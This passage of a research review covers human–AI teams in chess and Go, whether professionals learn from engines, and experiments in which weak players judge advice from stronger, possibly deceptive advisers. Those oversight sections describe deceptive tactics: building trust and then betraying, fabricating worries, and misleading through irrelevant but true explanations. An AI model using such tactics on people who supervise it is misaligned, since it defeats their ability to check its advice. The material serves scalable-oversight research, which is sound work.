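synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose a player scores 10% against an opponent, an engine scores 80%, and the two together score 70%. Augmentation is 60 points because the team outscores the player alone by that much, but synergy is −10 because the team scores less than the engine alone. The team would do better if the player left every move to the engine. In the wildfire game that Straitouri and colleagues studied, people with a restricted choice of actions beat both unaided people and the AI agent, so both measures were positive.

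That result is unusual. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that AI help improved people's performance on average, but that people and AI together did not on average beat the better of the two alone. They also classified 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that only seven evaluated synergy. None of the 28 studies involving language models did. The true number may be lower than seven, because the category does not separate synergy from improvement in the human's results.

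### From Advanced Chess to freestyle

Garry Kasparov introduced Advanced Chess in 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue. Each player could consult an engine during the game. The engine was supposed to calculate and check tactics, while the human supplied strategic judgement, candidate moves and long-range plans. In the first match, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. By Kasparov's account, the engines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match could not test whether a player with an engine outplays an engine alone, because neither player faced an engine alone.

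Freestyle tournaments, which began in 2005, did allow such a test. Teams could combine any number of people and engines, and became known as centaurs. Kasparov reported that two amateurs running three computers won the 2005 event ahead of grandmasters with engines, and concluded that a good method of working with engines could make up for weaker chess. Centaur teams also beat the strongest machines at that event. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) quotes Kasparov calling the combination of human strategy and computer tactics "overwhelming".

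This is the best-known evidence for synergy in chess, but it comes from a small number of games against the engines of 2005. Today's engines are far stronger, so people have much less to correct.

### Which skills predicted results?

Krakowski and colleagues collected all the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017, identified 112 participants with international chess ratings, and compared their results in three kinds of tournament. In engine tournaments, people choose and tune an engine beforehand, but it plays without them.

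| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length in ply | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Effect of a rating 183 points higher on the chance of winning | +22 points | none found | none found |

A player's chess rating mattered a great deal in conventional games but hardly at all once engines were involved. The engine's rating made no detectable difference either, probably because everyone could get a top engine free or cheaply.

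A person's record of working with engines did predict results. A record one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. In engine tournaments it lowered the chance of losing by about 8 percentage points, but that estimate rests on only about 28 decisive games, because 77% of the 122 games were drawn. People who were good at centaur chess were not especially good at ordinary chess.

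Strong players may simply have lost interest. The average rating of centaur players fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 by 2014. But the findings also held for 2005 to 2008, when many strong players were still taking part.

### Redundant, or doing a different job?

One interpretation is that the human became redundant. Once an engine is much stronger than its human partner, a partner who overrules it will usually choose a worse move. Ciancarini and Pareschi call such a human an "asymmetric error channel", with many chances to make the engine's choice worse and few to improve it.

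The other interpretation is that the human's job changed from choosing moves to choosing engines, adjusting their settings, preparing openings and deciding which lines deserved more analysis. The results of Krakowski and colleagues partly support this, because some people were consistently better at running engines than others.

Differences between operators don't show that a person and an engine together outplay the engine alone. Centaurs played only other centaurs, so the best operators may have improved their engines' play or may only have harmed it less than others did. Part of their skill could have been the discipline not to override a good move. Krakowski and colleagues looked for an explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments and found none, perhaps because players keep their settings secret.

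The answer also depends on what counts as the engine alone. A skilled operator may well improve on an engine running on its default settings. The operator has less to add during the game if an expert has already tuned the engine and built its opening library, although that preparation is also human work.

In Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiments with simulated teams, pairing Maia with Leela no longer helped once Leela was much stronger. Centaurs may have lost their advantage over engines in the same way, but showing this would require many games between centaurs and unassisted engines with the same hardware and time.

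The rise in draws makes such a test harder, because if engines rarely lose, even a helpful human has few opportunities to change the result. But the draw rates in the table do not show that removing the human causes more draws, because the centaur tournaments began in 2005 and the engine tournaments in 2014, when engines were stronger.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess is the oldest form of competitive chess that is now, in effect, centaur chess, because players have days to consider each move and may consult engines. A player's account, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with a score of +12 (twelve more wins than losses), three points ahead of the field. The author won a North American event with +9 as late as 1996, when publicly available engines were too weak to have much influence on play.

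Such margins are harder to achieve when every opponent can check each move with a strong engine. Even in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position and so makes memorised openings much less useful, players can finish tied. KSZGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* reports on a seven-player final that lasted from August 2022 to June 2026 and needed an additional tie-break, which favoured the player with the lower rating. Ties are more likely when most games are drawn, but one small final is little evidence of how often they happen. No engine competes alone in these events, so they can show whether some people still use engines better than others, but not whether people with engines outplay engines alone.

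### AlphaGo as a partner

At an event in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, the Go professionals Gu Li and Lian Xiao played against each other, each with a copy of AlphaGo as a partner. The human and the program on each team took turns making moves, much as in the tag-team chess of Hamade and colleagues. Lian Xiao's team won.

This is thin evidence about mixed teams in Go, because it was a single exhibition game with AlphaGo on both sides. The format also makes it unlikely that a team would outplay AlphaGo alone, since the weaker partner has to choose half of the team's moves. A useful experiment would have many such pairs play against AlphaGo alone and compare forced alternation with letting the human decide when to step in.

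### Do professionals play better after studying with engines?

Even if a person adds nothing to an engine during a game, studying with the engine may make them a better player and perhaps a better supervisor. Professional Go is a good place to look for this because players are not allowed to consult engines during official games. Unless they cheat, an improvement in their moves should reflect what they have learned. Researchers can also use a modern engine to grade games played before such engines existed.

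*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used the engine Leela Zero to grade 1.3 million moves that 357 Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. On average, a move lost 3.5 percentage points of win probability.

This loss barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. It fell clearly only after October 2017, when Leela Zero and similar programs became freely available. Players improved in the first 50 moves, but there was no visible improvement in moves 51 to 140, where their losses were largest. Professionals who were on military service and could not study with the programs did not improve.

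Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning and not from its moves alone. The open programs showed estimated winning chances and likely continuations, while AlphaGo's published games showed only moves. But the open programs also let players analyze any position as often as they liked, so the study cannot separate the value of seeing the analysis from the value of unlimited practice and feedback.

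In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied 1,241 Go professionals from several countries. The researchers graded the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, or 749,190 moves in total. They compared play before and after February 2017, when an updated version of Leela became the first publicly available program stronger than the best professionals.

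Before the release, the average move lost 2.47 points of winning chance. Afterwards it lost 0.756 points less, a drop of about 30%. The improvement was only about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the release but later reached as much as 1.3 points. This slow start is consistent with the Korean results. The number of serious errors per game, meaning moves that lost at least 10 points, fell by 34%.

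Players at every level improved, the weakest professionals slightly more than the strongest. Players under 27 gained 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. This age difference helps rule out a change that affected everyone equally, but no group lacked access to the programs. If older players also learned from them, the comparison understates the programs' effect.

The age difference is concentrated in the opening. Younger players' additional gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. Multiplying each average by its number of moves suggests that about two-thirds of this additional gain came from the first 30 moves.

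A program can help people without being stronger than they are. Choi and colleagues describe earlier research that compared Western European chess players, who could buy chess computers from 1977, with Soviet players, who got them from 1989. The computers helped mainly weaker players and those who lacked good opponents to practise against. In Go, however, Choi and colleagues found no improvement among professionals after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far below professional strength.

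### Copying or understanding?

The professionals certainly copied the engine. In the study by Choi and colleagues, their moves matched its first choice more often after 2017. The usual measure of decision quality cannot show whether they understood those moves, because copying improves the score whether or not the player has learned anything. When Shin and colleagues applied the measure to a 13-year-old professional who had secretly used an engine in one game, the player's average loss was 1.02 points in that game and 2.35 in other games.

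In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two. They used KataGo to grade 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. Decision quality changed little for the first 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

They also identified, in each game, the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the data. After 2016, players made this novel move earlier in the game. Before the change, novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for player and move number. Novel moves then improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which almost closed the gap.

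Four tests count against the idea that players only memorised engine moves:

- Decision quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice.
- It rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had departed from every earlier sequence by move 21.
- Players' replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from the engine's recommended line.
- Novelty still rose when the researchers added 600,000 engine moves to the record, as if they had been played before AlphaGo.

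These tests give convincing evidence against memorisation of whole games, but weaker evidence against memorisation of local patterns. Go players learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, and can use them in a whole-board position that nobody has seen before. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice, or another engine's first.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, identified 80,952 of those corner sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining each as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The four most common sequences made up 8–13% of the total every year before the engines arrived, and their share reached 37% afterwards. One sequence went from almost no use to 18.7%.

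The researchers also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all sequences. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common sequences to 20.

Novelty and uniformity can rise together because one study measures novelty in whole-board positions and the other measures uniformity in local patterns. Ten standard sequences in each of four corners give 10,000 combinations, even before counting differences in move order. Professionals can therefore reach new positions sooner while using fewer local patterns.

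The strongest players converged most. In 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of the sequences started by players in the top tenth of the rankings and 52.6% of those started by players in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players better understand engine moves that come without explanation. Or stronger players may simply prepare more thoroughly. Professionals spent less time on these sequences during games and more on later moves, which fits either explanation.

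The gains therefore probably include some understanding as well as a lot of copying. Players' replies improved even when the opponent departed from the main line, where anyone who had memorised only that line should have struggled. But there is little sign that players got much better at the middle of the game, where memorised sequences help least.

A chess experiment tested more directly whether people can learn an engine's ideas. As Ciancarini and Pareschi describe it, Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the internal states of AlphaZero, a self-taught program, and selected those that were teachable and new compared with human games. Four elite grandmasters studied example positions and performed better afterwards. This is evidence that experts can learn from a program, but four players are too few to show much about how reliably they do.

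Convergence may also make supervision less reliable. People who learn from the same engine may come to share its mistakes, and researchers who grade them with a similar engine would count those mistakes as improvements. The quality gains appear with both Leela Zero and KataGo, so a quirk of one program is unlikely to explain them, but the two programs could still share errors.

### Strategic tension from 1980 to 2026

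Decision quality does not show what kind of positions players choose to enter. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how far the fate of one part of the board depends on other parts, which they call strategic tension. They calculate it in four steps:

1. KataGo estimates who will end up owning each point on the board.
2. The researchers divide the board into connected groups of stones and contested empty areas.
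3. They add a stone at a random empty point, record how the expected ownership of each group and area changes, and repeat this many times. Two items have a strong link if their ownership tends to shift together, in the same or opposite directions. The link also depends on the distance between them, the size of the contested area and how much open space the groups have.
4. They put the strengths of all the links in a matrix and take its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, as the tension.

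If n groups are all linked to each other with strength w, the tension λ₁ is (n − 1)w, so three groups have twice the tension of two. When tension is high, a single move can affect several fights at once.

Cerioli and colleagues calculated a "tension load" for each of 12 periods between 1980 and 2026 by adding up the average tension over the first 200 ply, using about 150 professional games per period. The load rose over time, and a straight line accounts for 64% of the variation between periods (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002).

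The rise in tension began before AlphaGo. Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, increased from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its level in the earlier decades. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the start of the rise coincided with early search-based programs such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, and the 2015 release of a later version had no visible effect on professional move quality. Changes in playing style, or in which tournaments and players supplied the games, could also have started the trend. The higher level after 2016 is consistent with AI influence, but the straight-line fit cannot separate that influence from a trend already under way.

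Higher tension does not mean better play either. Among human players, tension falls steadily from 18 kyu to 9 dan, because beginners get into many cramped local fights and leave weak groups everywhere. Random moves also produce high tension.

To distinguish these cases, Cerioli and colleagues compared games by the average distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones. By these measures, modern professionals are closer to strong engines than earlier professionals were, mainly because their games now have more captures. But they play slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, while the engines in the study's tournament sample play farther from it.

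Professionals now seem more willing to leave several parts of the board unsettled at once, but they still find such positions difficult. In balanced games, their error rate rises through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the tournament engines' error rate stays low.

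## Can a weaker player tell good advice from bad?

Choosing advice that suits a player's level is hard even when the adviser wants to help. A more capable system may be mistaken or have a goal other than helping, and the person supervising it has to decide whether to follow its advice when they can't find the answer alone.

A chess experiment can closely reproduce the problem of supervising a stronger system by giving a weak player advice from stronger players or programs, some of it intended to make the player lose. This tests the common hope that recognising good work is easier than producing it. A player who would never have thought of the best move may still see that it is better than the alternatives once an adviser points it out.

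### Oracles that may want the player to lose

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed an experiment to test this but did not run it. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can affect the world only by sending messages to people. In their design, a player receives advice from an oracle far stronger than both the player and the opponent. The oracle is either friendly or "anti-aligned", meaning that it tries to make the player lose. The player knows how likely each type is but not which one they have. The anti-aligned type is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

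One proposal is to train four programs: a player, two oracles that advise it, and an opponent that has no information about the oracles. Without advice, the player and the opponent should be equally strong, so that any advantage comes from the advice. The player chooses a move before receiving the advice, then may only keep that move or switch to a recommended one, which shows whether the advice influences its choice.

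The main result would be the lowest chance of a friendly oracle at which the player does better by listening. Suppose a player wins half their games alone, 90% when blindly following a friendly oracle, and none when blindly following a hostile one. Blindly following the oracle wins more games than playing alone only if the chance that it is friendly is above 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. A player who still gains from listening when that chance is 30% must be telling some of the good advice from the bad.

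Miller and colleagues suggested many variants, each of which would answer a different question.

| Variant | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A larger skill gap between oracle and player | Whether advice stops being useful when the player understands less of it |
| Longer messages, with several moves or reasons | Whether extra information helps the player or gives a hostile oracle more room to mislead |
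| Questions from the player | How much cross-examination is worth |
| Advice from both oracles, or a debate between them | Whether a friendly oracle can expose a hostile one |
| An oracle that only wants the opponent's queen captured | How to handle an adviser whose goal partly conflicts with the player's |
| Human players | How much an oracle gains from understanding human psychology |
| Other tasks, such as designing a bridge in a simulator | Whether the lessons hold outside chess |

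A player who is almost certain to lose should try the oracle's advice even if the oracle is probably hostile, so following advice in such a position would reveal little about whether the player can tell good advice from bad. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the player's estimated chance of winning whenever the player changes a move.

A guessing game shows when a friendly oracle can prove itself. A player opens two of many doors, one after the other, and the oracle recommends a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle recommends the great prize first. A hostile oracle won't do the same, because it wants to keep that prize from the player, so a player who finds the great prize can trust the second recommendation. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types of oracle behave differently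 and the player can tell them apart.

The game changes if one door hides a trap that works only when opened second and does more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle will then give away the prize to win the player's trust, so a friendly oracle can do nothing to set itself apart. Chess resembles this game whenever one bad move can undo twenty good ones. But a hostile oracle in chess also takes a risk by giving good advice, because the player may reach a position that is easy to win without further help.

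The best move sometimes looks strange or even weak to a human, so a friendly oracle may need to choose good moves that also look good.

### The Deception Chess games

In October 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, suggested a version that people could play themselves. A chess player would have three expert advisers, two of them liars. Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, reported the first game on the forum LessWrong about two and a half weeks later. The rules were roughly these:

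- The player faces an opponent who is stronger than the player but weaker than the advisers.
- One adviser wants the player to win and two want the player to lose. The player does not know which is which.
- The advisers recommend moves, explain them and argue with each other, but may not use engines.

Zane organised only two games. The US ratings in the table are rough estimates.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
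|---|---|---|
| Player | 800–900 (US rating) | New to chess |
| Advisers | 1500–1600 (US rating) | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, officially 1600 but probably 1200–1300 on the US scale | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Time used | About 2.5 hours | Just over 2 hours |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |

In Game 1, the player won but was 70% confident that a dishonest adviser was the honest one. That adviser planned to build trust with mostly good advice and betray the player later, but the engine played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. The adviser estimated that another 15 moves might have been enough.

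One of the lies helped the player. On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an aggressive queen move. The trusted liar also thought it was the best move but made up a worry that the queen might get trapped. The player chose a more cautious move, and engine analysis later showed that the queen could have been trapped. Because of the lie, the player avoided a possibly losing blunder, and the liar seemed more trustworthy.

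Later, Zane recommended a pawn move that led to a simpler endgame, which Zane judged to be winning. The move looked like a sacrifice, so the others distrusted it and the player chose something else. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should avoid good moves that look suspicious. Miller and colleagues had foreseen this problem for friendly oracles.

The player concentrated on judging the moves rather than working out who was lying, avoided risky positions, and took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. The player felt that the advice had improved their play and found it much easier to compare recommended moves than to think of them, which supports the hope that judging is easier than producing. When all three advisers agree, the honest one must be among them, but may still be wrong.

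In Game 2, the decisive mistake came on move 22, when a dishonest adviser suggested capturing a rook and the honest one insisted that this was a terrible blunder. The player was short of time, took the rook immediately and lost the queen on the next move. After the game, the player was sure that the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying and, on learning that there were two liars, picked out the other with 90% confidence. This player judged the advisers correctly, though perhaps too late to help, whereas the player who won had misjudged them.

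Zane mainly blamed the lack of time but also worried about the larger skill gap. The advisers could hardly discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general strategic ideas, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify good moves.

These are anecdotes. By the Elo formula, a player 400 points weaker than the opponent should score about 0.09 points per game, so the win in Game 1 would be surprising without useful advice. But the ratings are guesses, and the engine gave away several pawns. Nobody played comparison games without advisers or with three honest ones. Even honest advisers can hurt a player who takes a first move from one and the follow-up from another, because the moves may belong to different plans. Language models with access to engines of various strengths could now fill all five roles, which would make hundreds of games practical.

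### Disputes over the rules

The player in Game 2 sometimes misread chess notation and once moved the wrong pawn as a result. Zane considered this a flaw in the experiment. A critic replied that the experiment should measure confusion, among other things, because people who take advice from AI will also misunderstand it, and good advisers should anticipate this. Others objected that a player who kept misreading notation would lose even if every adviser were honest, and that nobody would give an important technical task to a complete novice. The critic answered that today's experts may understand the hard parts of controlling a superhuman AI about as well as a novice understands programming.

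Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. Confusion belongs in a test of whether a novice can succeed with mixed advice. To find out how much harm the lies do, researchers need to subtract the losses that confusion causes by itself, which they could measure in games with three honest advisers.

Zane banned engines because advisers who relied on them could not explain their advice. Some forum users expected that giving engines only to the liars would make deception easy, but that giving them to everyone might favour the honest adviser. An ordinary engine looks for good moves, so its analysis directly supports honest advice. A liar has to invent supporting details, and each one is another chance to be caught in a contradiction. One compromise would let each adviser consult an engine three times per game.

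Another proposal was to have the advisers play each other from the current position and let the player copy the winner's move. A liar could win these test games only by playing well, so the player would get a good move either way. Zane rejected this because the experiment was meant to represent decisions that nobody can try out first, such as whether to release a dangerous AI. A ban on test games is hard to enforce, because when one adviser says that a move loses to a certain reply and another answers with a counter-reply, they have already begun to play out the game. One suggested remedy was to limit each adviser to one recommendation and one answer to a question.

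Even without test games, the player can see how earlier advice turned out. This exposes an adviser that lies carelessly, but a patient one can give good advice until the player trusts it and then lie, as in the game with the trapped door.

The design needs players at three levels of skill, with each level reliably beating the one below. By one estimate, a player one standard deviation better than the opponent wins 83% of games at Go, 73% at chess and only 54% at backgammon. A backgammon experiment would therefore need many more games to separate the effect of advice from luck, and its novices might improve quickly during it. Chess also has many more players to recruit from. Some people would still have preferred poker or backgammon, because hidden information or luck makes bad advice harder to recognise and perhaps makes the game more like real life.

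### How much does one move reveal?

A weaker player will struggle to tell which of two advisers is better from a single recommendation, even if neither is lying. Suppose one adviser blunders on 1% of moves and the other on 5%. Over a game of 40 moves, the first has a 67% chance of avoiding any blunder and the second only 13%. But if their blunders are independent, both will recommend a sound move in 94% of positions, and the player will learn almost nothing from those positions about which adviser is better.

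The difference is also hard to see when it consists of many small advantages instead of a few blunders. If a game is the sum of 30 equally important and independent moves, the stronger player's lead grows in proportion to the number of moves, but random variation grows only with its square root. A 300-point rating gap over the whole game therefore shrinks to 300/√30, or about 55 points, for one move. By the Elo formula, the stronger player's expected score is 0.85 over the game but only 0.58 on a single move. Both figures assume a perfect judge of moves, and a weaker player is far from that.

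A liar can exploit this by giving sincere advice on 39 of 40 moves and bad advice on the other. In Keren's simulations, one well-timed engine move raised the average result by about 0.2 points. A well-timed bad move could plausibly lower it by as much.

People have trouble spotting engine help even when they can study a whole game. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and researcher, asked more than 4,000 players with verified ratings whether anyone had cheated in each of seven games. They could see the engine's evaluation after every move and analyse the games with other engines. Chess.com reported in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that the players were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Spotting engine help and judging advice both require people to infer the source of a move from the move itself, though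 they are different tasks.

A more efficient experiment would use only positions in which the choice matters. In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane proposed that each position have one move clearly better than all others, which advisers rated about 2000 could almost always find and a weaker player could not. Most positions should depend on long-term strategy, because a player can often check a short tactical solution once someone has shown it.

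### Two written debates

Richard Willis, whose comments had prompted that plan, tried something similar in *AI debate*. He wrote arguments for an honest and a dishonest AI about two positions and asked forum readers which AI they believed.

In the first position, the two sides exchanged prepared statements. Three of the five readers who gave a clear answer chose the dishonest side, including one with a US rating of 2100. One of the two who chose correctly did so partly because the right move looked like one an engine would find. Another reader trusted the honest side at first but lost trust because it had overlooked a strong continuation, so an honest adviser's imperfect argument can look like deception. But the two moves were fairly close in strength, so choosing the wrong one was not a serious mistake.

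In the second position, readers could ask questions. One reader, who guessed their own strength at about 1450 on Chess.com, questioned both sides at length and then trusted the dishonest one with 75% confidence. The engine put White two pawns ahead after the honest side's move and two pawns behind after the dishonest side's. By the Lichess formula, the choice cut White's chance of winning from 68% to 32%.

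The reader had asked about several continuations, but not about the one that refuted the move. The dishonest side had dismissed that continuation at the start, and the reader accepted its reasoning. The honest side could have explained the refutation, but the rules allowed it only to answer the reader's questions, not to reply to its rival. A debate in which each side can rebut the other's claims would remove that obstacle, but the reader would still have to follow the rebuttal. Even with an engine's help afterwards, this reader could not see why Black was winning 12 ply later.

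Willis wrote both sides of the debates and knew the answers, so the results also depended on one person's skill at arguing for each move. Neither these debates nor the Deception Chess games can show how often a liar succeeds. No controlled study with enough games to measure this appears to exist yet.

### Ignoring good advice

Players can also go wrong by distrusting good advice. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* asked players at chess tournaments to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their answers after seeing those of a stronger or weaker adviser. None of the advisers were trying to deceive them.

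| Players | Correct before good advice | Correct after good advice | Possible gain from following advice whenever it was likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ability | 41.2% | 50.8% | 22 points |
| Lower ability | 32.9% | 42.5% | 30 points |

Stronger and weaker players both gained 9.6 percentage points, which was 44% of the possible gain for the stronger players and 32% for the weaker players. The weaker players had more to gain from good advice but were more likely to stick with their own first answer. An experiment on dishonest advice should therefore count rejected good advice as well as accepted bad advice. If it counted only accepted bad advice, a player who ignored all advice would get a perfect score.

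### Do explanations help?

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested whether explaining an engine's moves helps novices more than just showing the moves. For 60 people who knew the rules, they set endgames that White could win in fewer than five moves. The participants played White against Stockfish on three consecutive days. Each day they played three games without help, three with whatever help their group received, and three more without help. There were four groups:

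- One group received no help.
- Another saw the best move highlighted on the board.
- A third also received a written reason. Stockfish's evaluation was then a weighted sum of more than 100 factors, such as the king's safety. A program picked the factors that counted most towards the move and put them into a sentence.
- The last group received reasons that could also mention captures, checks and checkmates, which the researchers had added because Stockfish's list left them out.

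Only the last group did significantly better than the group without help in the unassisted games. It also won significantly more than the group that saw only highlighted moves, although its average move was not significantly better. It did not differ significantly from the group given reasons taken from Stockfish alone, so the experiment does not prove that the added facts caused the improvement. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

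The added reasons may have worked because they were about checkmates that were close. Showing someone a close checkmate is useful teaching, but it is easier than explaining a slow strategic advantage. Every recommendation was also correct, so participants got no practice rejecting bad ones.

Explanations affected confidence sooner than performance. On the first day, the four groups' results did not differ significantly, but people given the fullest explanations already believed more strongly that they had improved than people given no help did. If an adviser is dishonest, an explanation that creates confidence without understanding could be worse than no explanation.

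Current versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a neural network, so they no longer provide a list of named factors to turn into sentences. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, instead had language models look for reasons why one move is better than another. Each reason is a "motif", a yes-or-no statement about a position that a short computer program can check. A good motif should hold in positions that follow from the better move and not in those that follow from the weaker one.

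They tested explanations in 100 positions from master games. For each, the model saw four positions that could arise after the better move and four that could arise after the weaker move. The researchers then checked its motifs on 24 new positions:

- Eight followed the better move and kept its advantage.
- Eight followed the weaker move.
- Eight began with the better move but included a later mistake that lost the advantage.

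The generalisation score is the motif's lowest accuracy across the three groups. A motif that is right about seven of the eight positions in the first group, six in the second and two in the third scores 2/8, or 25%. The last group catches accidental differences. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" correctly separated the positions after the two moves, but it was still true after White had lost the advantage, so the pawn could not be the reason for the advantage.

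When Press and Golubev asked eight language models directly for explanations, the average scores ranged from 3% to 17%. Their method, BinProp, first has a model propose general motifs and keeps those that are more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. It then picks the motifs that best fit the move. This raised the scores to between 17% and 30%. In Go, with KataGo as the referee, BinProp also raised all eight models' scores, and the best average was 31%.

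Motifs with higher scores contain more real chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators, each from a random set of ten motifs. Evaluators built from sets with higher average scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which continuation was better, with a correlation of 0.66. They ran this check only for chess, and it measures agreement with the engine, not whether a person finds the explanation useful.

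Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and chose the higher-scoring one 61% of the time (95% interval 50% to 72%). They chose it 78% of the time on questions where everyone who answered agreed, but two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. If titled players often disagree about which explanation is better, weaker players will probably find it even harder to tell.

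The poor scores of ordinary explanations also show how an adviser could mislead someone without stating anything false. Many of the language models' motifs were true of the positions they had been shown but irrelevant to who was winning. A player who checks only whether an explanation matches the board would accept them. Press and Golubev could reject them by testing them on other continuations from Stockfish. A weaker player with that much help from a trusted engine would hardly need the adviser. The next test would be to show club players a good and a bad move, each with a fluent explanation, and see whether higher-scoring explanations help them choose the good one.

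## Which findings carry over to open-ended work?

Someone who supervises an AI system's medical advice or research plans usually has no equivalent of Stockfish to check the system's output. Chess and Go offer several conditions that most work lacks, and the findings differ in which of these they depend on.

| Condition in chess and Go | Findings that depend on it | What most work has instead |
|---|---|---|
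| Fixed rules | Anything based on search, or on playing a position out to the end | Consequences that nobody can simulate reliably |
| A short list of legal actions | Move prediction, majority voting, advice that narrows a player's choices | Free-form answers |
| An agreed goal | Tests of whether advice helps or harms | People who want different things, or are unsure what they want |
| A referee | Performance gap recovered, win-probability loss, studies of whether players improve | Expert opinion, delayed results, tests of part of the task |
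| One scale of skill | Skill conditioning, and pairing a "weak" party with a "strong" one | People who are good at one part of a job and bad at another |

Many tasks fall between board games and open-ended work. Programmers can run tests, but tests cover only part of what a program does. A multiple-choice exam has a short list of answers and a key, but no rules that would let a computer play out the consequences of each answer.

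Majority voting removes weak chess players' random mistakes because players choose from a short list of moves, so a model can count how often they choose each one. But if ten doctors each write a treatment plan, probably no two plans will be identical. Someone has to decide which plans count as the same before there can be a vote, and that takes much of the judgement that the vote was supposed to replace.

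### One training method in three domains

Burns and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether chess results carry over. They trained strong models on labels from weaker models in three domains: chess puzzles, 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and sentiment, and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model. A reward model predicts which of several chatbot answers people will prefer, and developers use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

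| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR with plain training | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more across small gaps | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |
| Effect of a larger student | PGR rises | PGR falls | PGR stays low |
| Effect of bootstrapping | Small improvement | Large improvement, especially for large students | None |
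| Best method tried | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

In chess, weak labels work worse as the student gets stronger, but this pattern does not hold for language tasks. Bootstrapping also helps in chess, but not in reward modelling, the domain closest to how developers train chatbots.

The confidence loss lets a student keep its own answer when the supervisor disagrees. Ordinary training penalises the student for departing from the supervisor's label, and the confidence loss adds a term that rewards confidence in the student's own prediction. Suppose the student predicts yes, the label is no, and the student's prediction carries 75% of the weight in training. The loss is then lowest when the student gives "yes" a probability of 75%, so its answer remains yes. Without the added term, training would push that probability towards zero.

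With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students and sometimes failed to help when supervisor and student were close in size. That makes sense, because a student should overrule its supervisor only if its own confident answers are right more often than the supervisor's.

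For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which answers people had preferred. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 10 to 20 percentage points, perhaps because it made the relevant concepts more prominent in the model. When they also stopped the weak-label training at the best moment, the PGR reached 30–40%, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

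The reversal is hard to explain because the domains differ in more than subject matter. The language tasks were yes-or-no questions, while a chess position offers dozens of moves. The supervisor's labels on language tasks included its uncertainty, whereas its chess labels were single moves. In reward modelling, the "correct" labels are human preferences. Testing the models on which of two chess moves is better would show how much of the reversal comes from the format.

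### How much could the student already do?

The domains also differ in the student's ability before any training, which the PGR formula leaves out. Burns and colleagues found that, on many language tasks, giving their largest models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning. PGR on language may therefore rise partly because large students need little from their supervisor.

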